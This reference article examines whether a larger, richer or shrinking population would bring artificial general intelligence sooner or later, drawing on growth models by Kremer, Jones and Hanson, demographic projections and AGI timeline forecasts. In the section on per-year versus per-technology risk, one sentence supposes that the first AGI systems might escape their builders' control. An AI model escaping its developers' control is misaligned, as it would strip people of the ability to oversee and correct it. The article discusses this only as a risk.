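# Whether population size and wealth change when artificial general intelligence arrives, and what that means for long-run risk

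## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence system that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do. Building one takes researchers, money and many computer chips, and larger or richer populations can supply more of all three. Some economists and philosophers have therefore asked whether a change in population or wealth would make AGI arrive sooner or later, and whether that would matter.

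This report covers two separate questions. The first is whether a larger or richer population makes AGI arrive sooner, and by how much. The second is whether an earlier or later arrival changes the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

Population affects long-run risk by this route only if it changes when AGI arrives and the arrival date changes how dangerous AGI is. Either can be true without the other. Suppose a billion extra people would bring AGI forward by ten years, but AGI is exactly as dangerous in 2040 as in 2050. Then the extra people don't change the risk by this route. Or suppose ten more years of preparation would halve the danger, but population moves the date by only a week. Then population has almost no effect on the risk. Even if both links hold, a larger population could raise or lower the risk,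 because earlier AGI could be safer or more dangerous.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"More people" can mean a larger population or a faster-growing one, and "more wealth" can mean greater wealth or faster-growing wealth. A country of 100 million people that has an average income of $20,000 and spends 1 per cent of its total output on AI has an AI budget of $20 billion a year (the figures are this reference's own illustration).

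- **Population size.** Double the population and the budget doubles to $40 billion. So does the number of people who might become researchers.
- **Income level.** Double the average income instead and the budget also reaches $40 billion, but nobody new has turned up to do the research.
- **Population growth.** Raise the birth rate, so that a level population starts to grow by 1 per cent a year. For about two decades the newcomers are children, who need schools and carers and invent nothing.
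- **Income growth.** Let income grow by 3 per cent a year rather than 1. This year's budget stays where it was. After ten years it stands at about $27 billion instead of $22 billion.

The source of the income growth also matters. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, distinguishes growth at the economic frontier, in the countries with the highest technology and income per person, from catch-up growth, in which poorer countries adopt existing technology. Catch-up growth adds customers and tax revenue, but it need not produce ideas that are new to the frontier economies.

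Population size and population growth can have different effects on the share of workers who choose research as a career. In *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, the economist Kevin Kuruc (2024) shows that in a simple model, a larger population doesn't change this share. Each patent sells to more customers in a bigger market, but the reward for making existing products rises just as much. Faster population growth does raise the share, because an invention made today will sell to more people in the future. So a small, fast-growing population can have more research per head than a large, slow-growing one.

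### What goes into AI progress

Researchers come from universities and technical jobs, so their number depends on population, schooling and migration, and on how many talented people choose AI over other fields. Computing power, the number of calculations that go into training or running AI systems, comes from chips, data centres and electricity. Researchers find better methods by testing ideas, usually with a lot of computing power. Customers, investors and governments provide the money that pays for everything else.

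AI systems now also do some of the researchers' work. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably explained most of the speed-up. If that is right, the amount of research being done has already begun to depend less on the number of people available to do it.

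Economists usually describe the link between people and progress with an idea production function, an equation for how fast technology improves. In the form Kuruc uses, it is:

growth rate of A = α(sN)^λ A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, which economists measure by how much an economy produces from a given quantity of workers and machines.
- N is the population and s is the share of it that does research, so sN is the number of researchers.
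- α (alpha) is how productive those researchers are.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly research speeds up when more people work at once. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. Above 1, they gain more from working together than they lose to duplication.
- β (beta) is how much harder further improvement becomes as technology advances.

The yearly percentage improvement in technology rises with the number of researchers and, if β is above zero, falls as technology advances.

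Suppose technology is improving by 2 per cent a year, λ is 0.75 and β is 1 (again this reference's own illustration, since economists disagree about the true values). Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, which raises it to 3.4 per cent. The rate less than doubles because some of the new researchers duplicate other people's work. Once technology is twice as advanced, a β of 1 means the rate halves to 1.7 per cent, so the doubled workforce makes slower progress than the original one did at the start. Getting back to 2 per cent would take about two and a half times the original number of researchers.

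In Kuruc's discussion, a given research effort produces bigger absolute steps as technology advances if β is below 1, and smaller ones if β is above 1. Kuruc reports that values above 1 fit the historical record better. The percentage growth rate, however, falls whenever β is above zero, unless research effort rises to make up for it.

That is the core of semi-endogenous growth theory, which holds that lasting growth in income per person needs a growing number of researchers, because ideas get harder to find. The historical pattern fits. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years, while income per person at the frontier has grown only at a constant rate. On this theory, a population that levels off still makes progress, but the percentage rate of progress keeps falling. The economist Robin Hanson goes further and expects a shrinking population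 to bring a long pause in innovation.

Economists designed the equation for whole economies, so applying it to AI requires care. It has no term for computing power. If AI progress depends mostly on chips, adding researchers does less than the equation implies, and the main question is how population and wealth affect the supply of chips. The equation also treats N as a count of people, which was a safe assumption until recently.

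### How many people there will be

Growth models often take the future number of workers from official population projections. Davidson examined studies of world output to 2100 and found that all of them set the labour supply from outside the model, often with United Nations figures.

The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, its demographers estimated an 80 per cent probability that the population will peak this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. The United Nations still listed that edition as current in September 2026.

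The change is due to falling fertility. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* reports that fertility, the average number of births per woman, fell from over five in the 1960s to about 2.25 in 2023. More than two-thirds of humanity now live in countries below replacement fertility, the rate of about 2.1 that keeps a population level in the long run.

Some economists think the UN numbers are too high. In a paper that circulated in August 2026, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier than the UN projects and 1.3 billion lower. They also put global replacement fertility nearer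 2.20, because more children die young in poor countries. Their most concrete evidence is that, in recent data, 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), 219 of the 236 country trends they estimated point downwards and none is levelling off.

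Part of this dispute is about current fertility, which nobody can measure precisely because many births go unregistered. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three estimates of world fertility: 2.2, 2.25 and 2.29 births per woman. The lowest is already at the replacement level of 2.20. The bigger disagreement is over whether very low fertility recovers. In the 1990s fertility fell below 1.3 in much of southern, central and eastern Europe, then rose in most of those countries over the next decade. But *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) finds that, of the 55 countries and territories that had fallen below 1.5 by 2006, more than half now have fertility at or below the lowest level they had reached by then. That paper's forecasting model uses only past fertility and does not assume a recovery. It projects more populations below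 1.5 than the UN does, but fewer below 1.3 than the Global Burden of Disease project, another large forecasting effort.

The UN projection does look high, but it is harder to say by how much. The shortfall in 37 countries may not extend to others, and the date of the peak depends on what people decide over the next thirty years, many of whom are still children.

### When AGI might arrive

An AGI timeline is a forecast, usually a range of probabilities, of when AGI will first exist. Published timelines differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026, after the METR study, the group's forecasters had revised their dates again and expected an AI that can take over AI research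 in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Mowshowitz, who quotes the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

Older forecasts put the date much later. In 2021 Davidson reported his colleague Ajeya Cotra's forecast for "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that makes world output grow by about 20 to 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the rate at the time. She put the chance of its arrival at about 50 per cent by 2050 and about 80 per cent by 2100. Davidson found those figures broadly in line with surveys of AI experts.

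Some of the gap comes from definitions. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. That could happen years before AI can do the work of a lawyer or a hospital manager. Cotra's milestone is economic, and world output might take years to speed up that much even after the necessary AI exists. But definitions can't explain the whole gap, because automating all white-collar work is also a demanding target, and the AI Futures forecasters think it might happen before 2028.

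The age of the estimates explains more of the disagreement, since Cotra made hers over five years before the METR study came out. But people who look at the same recent evidence also disagree. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam objects that forecasts of AGI arriving soon rely on benchmark tasks with clear right answers. He argues that records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it handling only much shorter tasks, and that at OpenAI the length of task AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

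The AI Futures forecasts have also shifted. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, but within a year the forecasters had reversed most of that delay. Forecasts that move by years every few months deserve wide error bars. Still, nearly all of these dates fall before the UN's projected population peak in the 2080s, and most also fall before the critics' projected peak in 2056. The disagreement over when population peaks therefore affects the date of AGI only if AGI arrives late.

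### Danger that builds up and danger met once

Whether a change in AGI's arrival date matters for survival depends on the kind of danger humanity faces. Kuruc uses two simple cases. In one, an asteroid might hit the Earth in any given year, regardless of what people have invented. This is a risk per year, so it accumulates with time. In the other, some future invention is so dangerous that humanity dies out soon after somebody makes it. This is a risk per technology, which people face once, when they reach that technology, however long that takes.

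The following numbers are this reference's own illustration of the difference. If the chance of a fatal asteroid is one in a million each year, delaying AGI by a century adds about one chance in ten thousand of dying before it arrives. If the first AGI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and nothing about its builders or their safeguards changes in the meantime, that chance is the same whether AGI arrives in 2035 or 2135.

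Forecasters think human causes are far more likely than natural ones to drive humanity extinct. In a large forecasting exercise that Kuruc cites, forecasters with strong track records put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and specialists in particular dangers put it at 6 per cent. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes at about 0.004 per cent.

Some human-caused risks, though, recur every year instead of being faced only once. Nuclear weapons, for example, have posed a danger every year since they were invented. AGI could pose both kinds of risk. The first systems might escape their builders' control, a danger concentrated around AGI's arrival, and people might misuse later systems for as long as such systems exist. Delaying AGI reduces the danger at arrival only if somebody uses the time to make AGI safer, and meanwhile the yearly risks from everything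 else add up.

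## The view that more people and more wealth bring AGI sooner

Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. The cost of discovering an idea is also the same however many people use it. Kuruc starts from this property and argues that, other things equal, an economy with more people and more resources will discover more useful ideas. If AGI needs a certain stock of ideas and a certain quantity of chips, a larger and richer world should build it sooner.

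### From people and money to AI progress

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 becomes an AI researcher. A world of 8 billion people would then have 800,000 AI researchers, and a world of 10 billion would have a million. The larger group can try more ideas at once, so the field moves faster, though less than 25% faster if researchers duplicate each other's work. However, a baby born in 2026 is unlikely to publish research before about 2050.

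Wealth can add researchers without extra births. Richer families and governments pay for more years of school, and a richer economy can spare more graduates for laboratories. In the idea production function, this raises s, the share of people who do research. Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* calls this "effective population" growth, and gives the example of enabling more people in poor countries to become scientists. This adds researchers faster than a baby boom because the future researchers have already been born, but it has a limit because the share can't pass 100 per cent.

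Researchers need money for computing power. Hauke Hillebrandt, who in 2024 published forecasts of national income to 2050, cites two estimates that the cost of a single training run will reach an economic ceiling at around 1 per cent of US output. On his figures for the US economy, that ceiling would rise from about $200 billion in 2020 to $340 billion in 2050. Companies can then train bigger systems and run more experiments, whether the extra output comes from more Americans or richer ones.

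A company pays for training before it sells anything, so it also needs enough customers to recover the cost. If a system costs $50 billion to train and each customer brings in $100 of profit (again this reference's own illustration), the company breaks even at 500 million customers. If only 300 million people can afford the product, nobody builds it until training gets cheaper. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, notes that in two well-known growth models this market effect makes total research rise by more than the population does.

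The same arithmetic applies to hardware. A $20 billion chip factory adds $2,000 to the price of each chip if it makes 10 million chips, but only $500 if it makes 40 million. Manufacturers also waste fewer chips as they gain practice. The buyers don't need to be interested in AI. People who wanted better video games paid for much of the early development of the graphics chips that AI researchers later used.

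A larger population also contains more exceptionally talented people. If one person in a million could make a major discovery, a population of 8 billion contains 8,000 such people and a population of 10 billion contains 10,000. Wealth matters too, because a gifted child who leaves school at eleven will probably never discover anything. A later section looks at how much talent the world misses this way.

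More people can also make each person poorer, which works against several of these channels. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, weigh the gain from extra innovation against the loss from sharing limited natural resources among more people. Kremer worked out when extra people would reduce total invention in a farming economy. If land accounts for a third of output, each person's chance of inventing something would have to rise faster than the cube of income, so that a 10 per cent fall in income cut that chance by more than 27 per cent. Kremer doesn't rule this out, but the condition is demanding, and harder still to meet in an economy that depends less on land.

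### Why long-run progress depends on population growth

The idea production function was:

growth rate of A = α(sN)^λ A^(−β)

Suppose technology settles into steady growth at some constant rate g. The right-hand side must then stay constant as well. Hold α and s fixed, and let population grow at a rate n. N^λ then grows at λn a year, while A^(−β) shrinks at βg a year. These two changes cancel only if λn = βg, which gives:

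g = λn/β

If β is above zero, technology growth moves towards this rate, λn/β. Above it, ideas get harder to find too quickly for new researchers to make up for it, so growth slows. Below it, new researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, so growth speeds up.

With the previous section's illustrative values of λ = 0.75 and β = 1, technology improves by 0.75 per cent a year in the long run if the population grows by 1 per cent a year, and by 1.5 per cent if it grows by 2 per cent. If the population stays level, the rate of improvement gradually falls towards zero. A shrinking population raises a further problem, discussed in the next section.

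The true values of λ and β are uncertain. Kremer, who credits the formula to the economist Charles Jones, assumed that technology grows by 2 per cent a year in the leading economies and population by 1 per cent. These rates imply that λ is twice β, and from this ratio and the long-run history of population he got λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. Those values are much more favourable to this view than Kuruc's reading of the evidence, which puts β above 1. One weakness of Kremer's estimate is that he attributes all of the growth to rising population. If the number of researchers was growing by 4 per cent a year, because a larger share of people went into research, the same 2 per cent growth in technology would imply that λ is only half of β.

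Neither the population's size nor its wealth appears in the long-run growth rate, λn/β. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress for a while, and then growth returns to its old rate. Size still affects when AGI arrives, because AGI is a level of technology that somebody reaches once, and a temporary burst of progress brings that date forward.

### Why a larger population gets there earlier

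Kuruc (2024), in *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History*, another version of the paper discussed earlier, shows this by adding up progress over time. Set λ to 1, so that researchers neither duplicate nor help each other, and keep α and s constant. The equation then rearranges to:

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βαs × (person-years lived since time 0)

A person-year is one person living for one year. The level of technology depends only on how many person-years people have lived so far, not on the calendar date.

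Suppose a technology needs another 240 billion person-years of work (this reference's own illustration). A steady population of 8 billion would reach it in 30 years, and one of 10 billion in 24. The larger population gets there first whenever λ is above zero, but duplicated work reduces its lead if λ is below 1. With a λ of 0.75, it takes a little over 25 years.

These conclusions all follow from the equation, so they are only as reliable as the equation. Kremer made the best-known attempt to check the link between population and technology against history.

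### Kremer's test on a million years of history

Nobody recorded the rate of technological progress in the Stone Age, so Kremer used population growth as a substitute. He assumed that before modern times population grew until food ran short, so better technology fed more people instead of making the same number of people richer. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, later found support for this assumption by comparing pre-industrial societies.

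If technology limits population, population growth can serve as a measure of technological progress. Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of how many others are alive. Twice as many people should then improve technology twice as fast, so population should grow faster the larger it gets.

He tested this with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s, growth had reached about 2 per cent. Across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster. The relationship also held when he dropped everything before 200 BC, used three other sets of population estimates, or looked at Europe, China and India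 separately.

Kremer's other test compares regions that lost contact with each other. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted and rising seas drowned the land bridges between them. The regions presumably started with similar technology, and the larger ones had room for more people. By about 1500, when European ships reconnected the Americas with the Old World, Kremer's figures looked like this:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
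|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars but lagged behind the Old World. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24.

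That is suggestive, but there are only four inhabited regions, and they differed in more than population. A bigger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model's population densities don't match well either. When Kremer set his model to reproduce the Old World's density, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the figure in his table.

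Tasmania's isolation may also have limited its technology as much as its small population did. Diamond, in *Jared Diamond Talk*, agrees that more people make any given invention more likely. He adds that nearly every society gets most of its technology from outside, which Tasmanians couldn't do, and that by about 1500 BC they had lost both fishing and the bone tools their ancestors used. Two comparisons of tool kits, published in 2005 and 2008, found no link between a society's population and the variety or complexity of its tools. But most of those societies lived in north-western North America, where neighbouring groups probably met often, so each group's own population may have been the wrong measure. Kremer similarly argues that although Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), its small population doesn't hold it back because it can use inventions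 from everywhere.

The long time series has attracted more criticism than the regional comparison. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* objects that the premodern figures are mostly "extremely unreliable" and that Kremer's estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single source. It argues that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a steady acceleration over millennia. One reply in the discussion of that paper is that growth would still have accelerated without Kremer's exact pattern, even if it rose less than in proportion to the size of the economy, roughly with its 0.55th power. That answers the objection about the shape of the curve, but the data remain unreliable. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the fit with acceleration reasonable but ambiguous, which seems fair.

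Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Collins, in *More people, more ideas*, points out that better technology would raise population wherever the technology came from, and that human brains changed over the million years in question. Kremer anticipated part of this objection by considering whether technology might drive its own growth, with population only following. He calculates that a doubling of technology would then have to make its growth rate eight times as high to produce the historical pattern. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate.

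Davidson describes the old pattern as a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The loop broke down from about 1880, as people in the leading economies responded to higher output by having fewer children. Open Philanthropy recalls that in 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated the earlier population trend and found that world population would become infinite in 2026. Kremer presumes that they were joking, because the date they chose was Friday 13 November.

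The most damaging objection to applying this view to AGI concerns timescale. Marginal Revolution's *What do we know about population and technological progress?* (2011) accepts that a million people have more ideas than ten, and that recent centuries saw more progress than the Dark Ages, but it found a largely negative relationship between population and progress over the previous eighty years or so. Semi-endogenous growth theory can explain this, because progress can slow while population rises if ideas are getting harder to find. But Kremer says that differences in economic and political institutions can swamp the effect of population over shorter periods. His evidence makes it likely that population size matters over thousands of years, but it can't show that an extra billion people would bring a particular invention forward within the next thirty.

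### Hillebrandt's forecast for 2050

Hillebrandt's argument covers the next few decades and relies mainly on wealth. Using a 2017 model by the consultancy PwC, he projects that income per person, adjusted for lower local prices, will rise between 2020 and 2050 from $19,000 to $43,000 in China and from $8,000 to $26,000 in India. Total output in the 32 countries he lists would grow from $116 trillion to $259 trillion, or 2.2 times. Their combined population would grow by only 15 per cent, and China's would fall, so most of the growth in output comes from higher income per person.

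He then estimates how rising incomes would affect the number of researchers. By 2050, he says, India would be about as rich as Russia is now and China about as rich as Japan. If each also had as many researchers per head as those countries do, the world's research workforce of 10 million would double. More researchers would improve AI methods and lower the price of computing power. He also suggests that global spending on research and development might double, and that China will produce about 80 million new workers with degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics by 2040.

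The doubling of the workforce follows from his premises. India and China would together have about 3 billion people, so another 10 million researchers means roughly one more for every 300 people, which is a large increase but not an absurd one. But he assumes that the two countries will match Russia and Japan in researchers per head, and he also assumes the income growth behind this. Another model he consulted, from the statistics organisation Gapminder, gives India only $17,000 per person in 2050. The PwC model also uses technological progress as an input, so it can't show how much that progress would speed up if growth were faster.

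His spending figures are less reliable. He puts current research and development at about $1 trillion in one place and $2.4 trillion a year in another. The doubling assumes that spending grows as fast as output. This could be too cautious, since by his account the share of world output spent on research has risen from about 2 to 2.5 per cent since 2015, and richer countries tend to spend a larger share. Adjusting for local prices could make the estimate too high, because lower prices in China make salaries go further there but don't make imported chips cheaper. Hillebrandt reports that at market exchange rates a Goldman Sachs model gives China about $25,000 per person in 2050, not $43,000.

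About 11 million people would graduate each year, around half of them in technical subjects. That gives about 80 million technical graduates over 15 years, very few of whom would work on AI.

Even if the research workforce doubles, progress might not be faster than today. Doubling between 2024 and 2050 means growth of about 2.7 per cent a year. With λ = 0.75 and β = 1, that would sustain technological growth of about 2 per cent a year (this reference's own calculation), which is roughly the rate at which income per person has grown at the frontier since 1900. The extra researchers would still bring AGI sooner than if they had never been trained, but mainly by preventing a slowdown.

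### Whether growth reaches AI research in time

General growth changes the date of AGI only if it reaches AI research. Ten million new researchers would do little for AI if nearly all of them worked on crops, drugs and car engines, except where their work made chips or electricity cheaper. Most of the growth Hillebrandt expects in China and India is also catch-up growth, which needn't produce new ideas. But growth can still speed up AI through the market channel, which doesn't require the growing country to do AI research. An office worker in Mumbai who pays for an AI subscription helps fund the next system.

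The growth also has to come early enough to affect when AGI arrives. In Hillebrandt's projections, output in 2030 is only about a third higher than in 2020. If AGI arrives before 2030, as some forecasters think it might, most of the new wealth and nearly all of the new researchers will come too late. Children born now will come too late even if AGI arrives in 2045. The case for this view is therefore much stronger if AGI is still decades away.

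## The view that a shrinking population could stop AGI from arriving

In the last section's equations, a population of constant size keeps improving its technology forever, though more and more slowly, but a shrinking population might not. If the number of people falls by the same percentage every year, the total number of person-years still to come is finite, which limits how many more ideas people can find. If AGI requires more ideas than that, it never arrives.

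If a population of 8 billion shrinks by 1 per cent a year, its members and all their descendants will live about 800 billion more person-years (this reference's own illustration, with λ = 1). They would reach the last section's example technology, which needs 240 billion person-years, in 36 years, compared with 30 for a constant population. But if the technology needed 900 billion person-years, the shrinking population would never reach it, while a constant one would in about 112 years.

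### Jones's empty planet

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out where income would end up in such a world. He calls the outcome the "Empty Planet", which is also the title of a 2019 book by Bricker and Ibbitson on population decline. He uses the same idea production function as before, but assumes that everybody contributes ideas, so s drops out. If the population shrinks at a rate η (eta), research effort N^λ shrinks at a rate λη. Add up that effort over the whole future and the total is N₀^λ/(λη), where N₀ is today's population. This total is finite, so technology levels off, and income per person levels off with it:

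y*/y₀ = (1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ)

- y₀ is income per person today and y* is the level it finally approaches.
- g is the growth rate of income per person today.
- η is the rate at which the population shrinks.
- λ means the same as in the idea production function.
- γ (gamma) equals λσ/β, where σ (sigma) is how strongly better technology raises income. It is high if ideas raise income a lot and don't get much harder to find.

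*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2021), a set of slides for a talk on the same model, sets g at 2 per cent, η at 1 per cent, γ at 1/3 and λ at 1. Then g/(γη) is 6, and income per person levels off at about 1.9 times today's level (the cube root of 7). An economy that kept growing at 2 per cent would reach that level in about 33 years. The published paper starts from growth of 1 per cent instead, and income ends 60 to 90 per cent above today's.

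The slowdown takes a long time. Jones says technology would need 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling. Those figures seem to be for a population that shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year, because at 1 per cent his formula gives about 49 to 73 years (this report's calculation).

The height of the ceiling depends heavily on β. The γ of 1/3 comes from estimates that ideas are quickly getting harder to find, with β around 3. If β were zero, income in the 2021 example would end at 7.4 times today's level. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Klüppel and Knott that found no sign of ideas getting harder to find, although research had become less productive for other reasons. So there is a ceiling either way, but it could be several times higher than in Jones's main example.

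Jones says his results are "not a forecast". They also can't show whether technology would stop advancing before AGI arrives, because nobody knows how much more technology AGI needs. If it needs only a little more, an economy that stops growing at 1.9 times today's income could still build it.

### Hanson's innovation pause

Robin Hanson uses a similar argument to set a deadline in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He apparently wrote it in late 2023, since he puts "73.3 years from now" at about 2097. He argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, and that firms and governments have long tried to get more innovation than that, with little success. In his account, if falling fertility shrinks the population, and therefore the economy, innovation slows to almost nothing and doesn't restart until long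 after fertility recovers, plausibly many centuries later.

To estimate how much innovation is left, Hanson assumes that the economy grows at its usual rate until a peak and then shrinks forever. He asks how many more years of usual growth would produce the same total output as the entire period of decline.

Set output at the peak to 1 a year. If the economy had kept growing and doubled every D years, its total output over the next T years would be:

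(D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

If it halves every H years instead, its total output over the entire future is H/ln 2. Setting the two equal gives 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, so:

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson puts D at 23.9 years, roughly the doubling time of the world economy since 1980. He uses population as a stand-in for the economy once it starts to shrink, and assumes the peak comes in 30 years.

| Births per woman | Halving time H (years) | Innovation left after the peak, T (years' worth) | Total including 30 years of growth |
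|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 | 28.0 | 58.0 |
| 1.48 | 60 | 43.3 | 73.3 |
| 1.68 | 120 | 61.9 | 91.9 |

These are years' worth of innovation at the usual pace, not calendar years. Suppose AGI is 60 years away at that pace (this reference's own illustration). In the middle case, the first 30 years pass as normal, but the remaining 30 years' worth of innovation takes about 70 years, so AGI arrives in about a century. If AGI is 75 years away at the usual pace, it doesn't arrive until the population recovers.

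Hanson thinks no reasonable change to his assumptions alters the answer much, and expects at most a century's worth of further innovation. But the date of the population peak matters more than he allows. His date, thirty years from 2023, is close to the 2056 peak that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project. If the peak comes in the mid-2080s, as the UN projects, this reference calculates that the middle case rises from 73 to about 103 years' worth of innovation, which is over his limit.

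Using population as a stand-in for the economy is less of a problem. Rising income per person can keep an economy growing after its population starts to shrink, but not for long if ideas are getting harder to find. In Jones's 2021 example, total output would peak about 13 years after the population did.

### More of the population in research

Research is a small part of the economy and could grow while the rest shrinks, though Hanson ties innovation to the economy as a whole. Population growth was also a minor source of past growth. Almeida and colleagues cite a calculation by Jones that it accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of the 2 per cent average annual growth of the past 75 years. The rest came from better education, better use of people and resources, and a larger share of people in research. None of these can keep rising for ever, but they could rise for long enough to matter.

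Hillebrandt counts 10 million researchers, or about one person in 800. If the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, that share has to double every 70 years to keep the number of researchers level, and after two centuries it would still be only one in 100.

Keeping technology growing at a steady rate is much harder. With Jones's β of 3 and λ of 1, growth of 1 per cent a year needs 3 per cent more researchers each year. In a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the share of people in research would have to double about every 18 years, and would reach one in ten after roughly 110 years (these figures are this reference's own illustration). Long before then, laboratories would probably be hiring people with little talent for the work. Still, raising the share would allow several more decades of progress than Jones's formula does, and AI could get more than its share of that progress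 by drawing researchers from other fields.

### Whether births will recover

Jones and Hanson accept that the decline might reverse. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose fertility has been above seven births per woman in recent decades. If such groups keep their high fertility and their children remain members, they will eventually make up most of the population, which will then grow again.

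That would take a long time. A group of 2 million people that triples every 30 years needs about 225 years to reach 8 billion (this reference's own illustration). Hanson also doubts that these groups would restart innovation. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* (Overcoming Bias), he expects insular groups such as the Amish to repopulate the world and discard many modern values and inventions. That is speculative, since nobody knows how such groups will view machine learning in 2250. But even if they do innovate, they would grow too slowly to prevent the pause, though they can end it.

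A general recovery in birth rates could come sooner, but the evidence for one is weak. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) blames the decline in birth rates on modern life, which makes it easy to have no children and more expensive to have a third. Noahpinion's *Let's save the human species!* reports that the decline has sped up since the mid-2010s and that statistical agencies keep cutting their projections. It puts China's fertility at about 0.93, below the lowest of Hanson's three cases.

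Governments could try to reverse the decline by paying people to have children. Hanson thinks large enough payments would work and that governments could borrow the money, but he doubts that elites would accept the likely losses in gender equality and years of schooling. In Jones's model, waiting can make the decline permanent. A government that weighs everyone's welfare wants more births partly because children grow up to produce ideas. But once technology growth has fallen below about 0.1 per cent a year, an extra child adds so little to progress that even this government chooses a birth rate too low to stop the decline.

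AI makes future fertility harder to predict. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, Sumner sees no sign that the causes of low fertility will go away, but can imagine robots making parenthood so much easier that large families become normal, or entertainment so good that people have even fewer children. If AI that capable did raise fertility, the recovery would come too late to affect whether people could build AGI.

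### Scarce workers and the reward for automation

When workers are scarce, employers have more reason to replace them with machines. A shrinking population might therefore bring AGI sooner by making it more profitable.

The best evidence that ageing encourages automation comes from factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, compared the spread of industrial robots across countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the number of workers over 55 relative to those aged 21 to 55. Countries that aged faster installed more robots, and ageing explained about 35 per cent of the differences between countries. A rise of 10 percentage points in their measure went with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period. The pattern held when they predicted ageing from past birth rates, so it wasn't just the result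 of workers moving to or from countries that were automating. Fast-ageing countries also patented and exported more automation technology.

This finding is hard to extend to AGI. Acemoglu and Restrepo trace the effect to a shortage of younger and middle-aged people for manual production work, while AGI would do mental work. They found no such effect for computers. They also found that the mix of ages explained the result, rather than the population's size or its slower growth. A population that shrinks at a steady rate eventually stops getting older.

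Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) cover AI directly in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, which models the world economy as 17 regions. Each region switches to the latest automation technology when that would raise its output, which happens sooner where labour is expensive and capital is cheap. They ran the model with the UN's 2017 population projections and again with the 2024 ones, which have 8.9 per cent fewer people in 2100. World output in 2100 was 10 per cent lower with the 2024 projections, but adoption of the technology hardly changed. The model takes the speed of AI progress as given, so it can't show whether a shortage of workers would lead anyone to invent AGI sooner.

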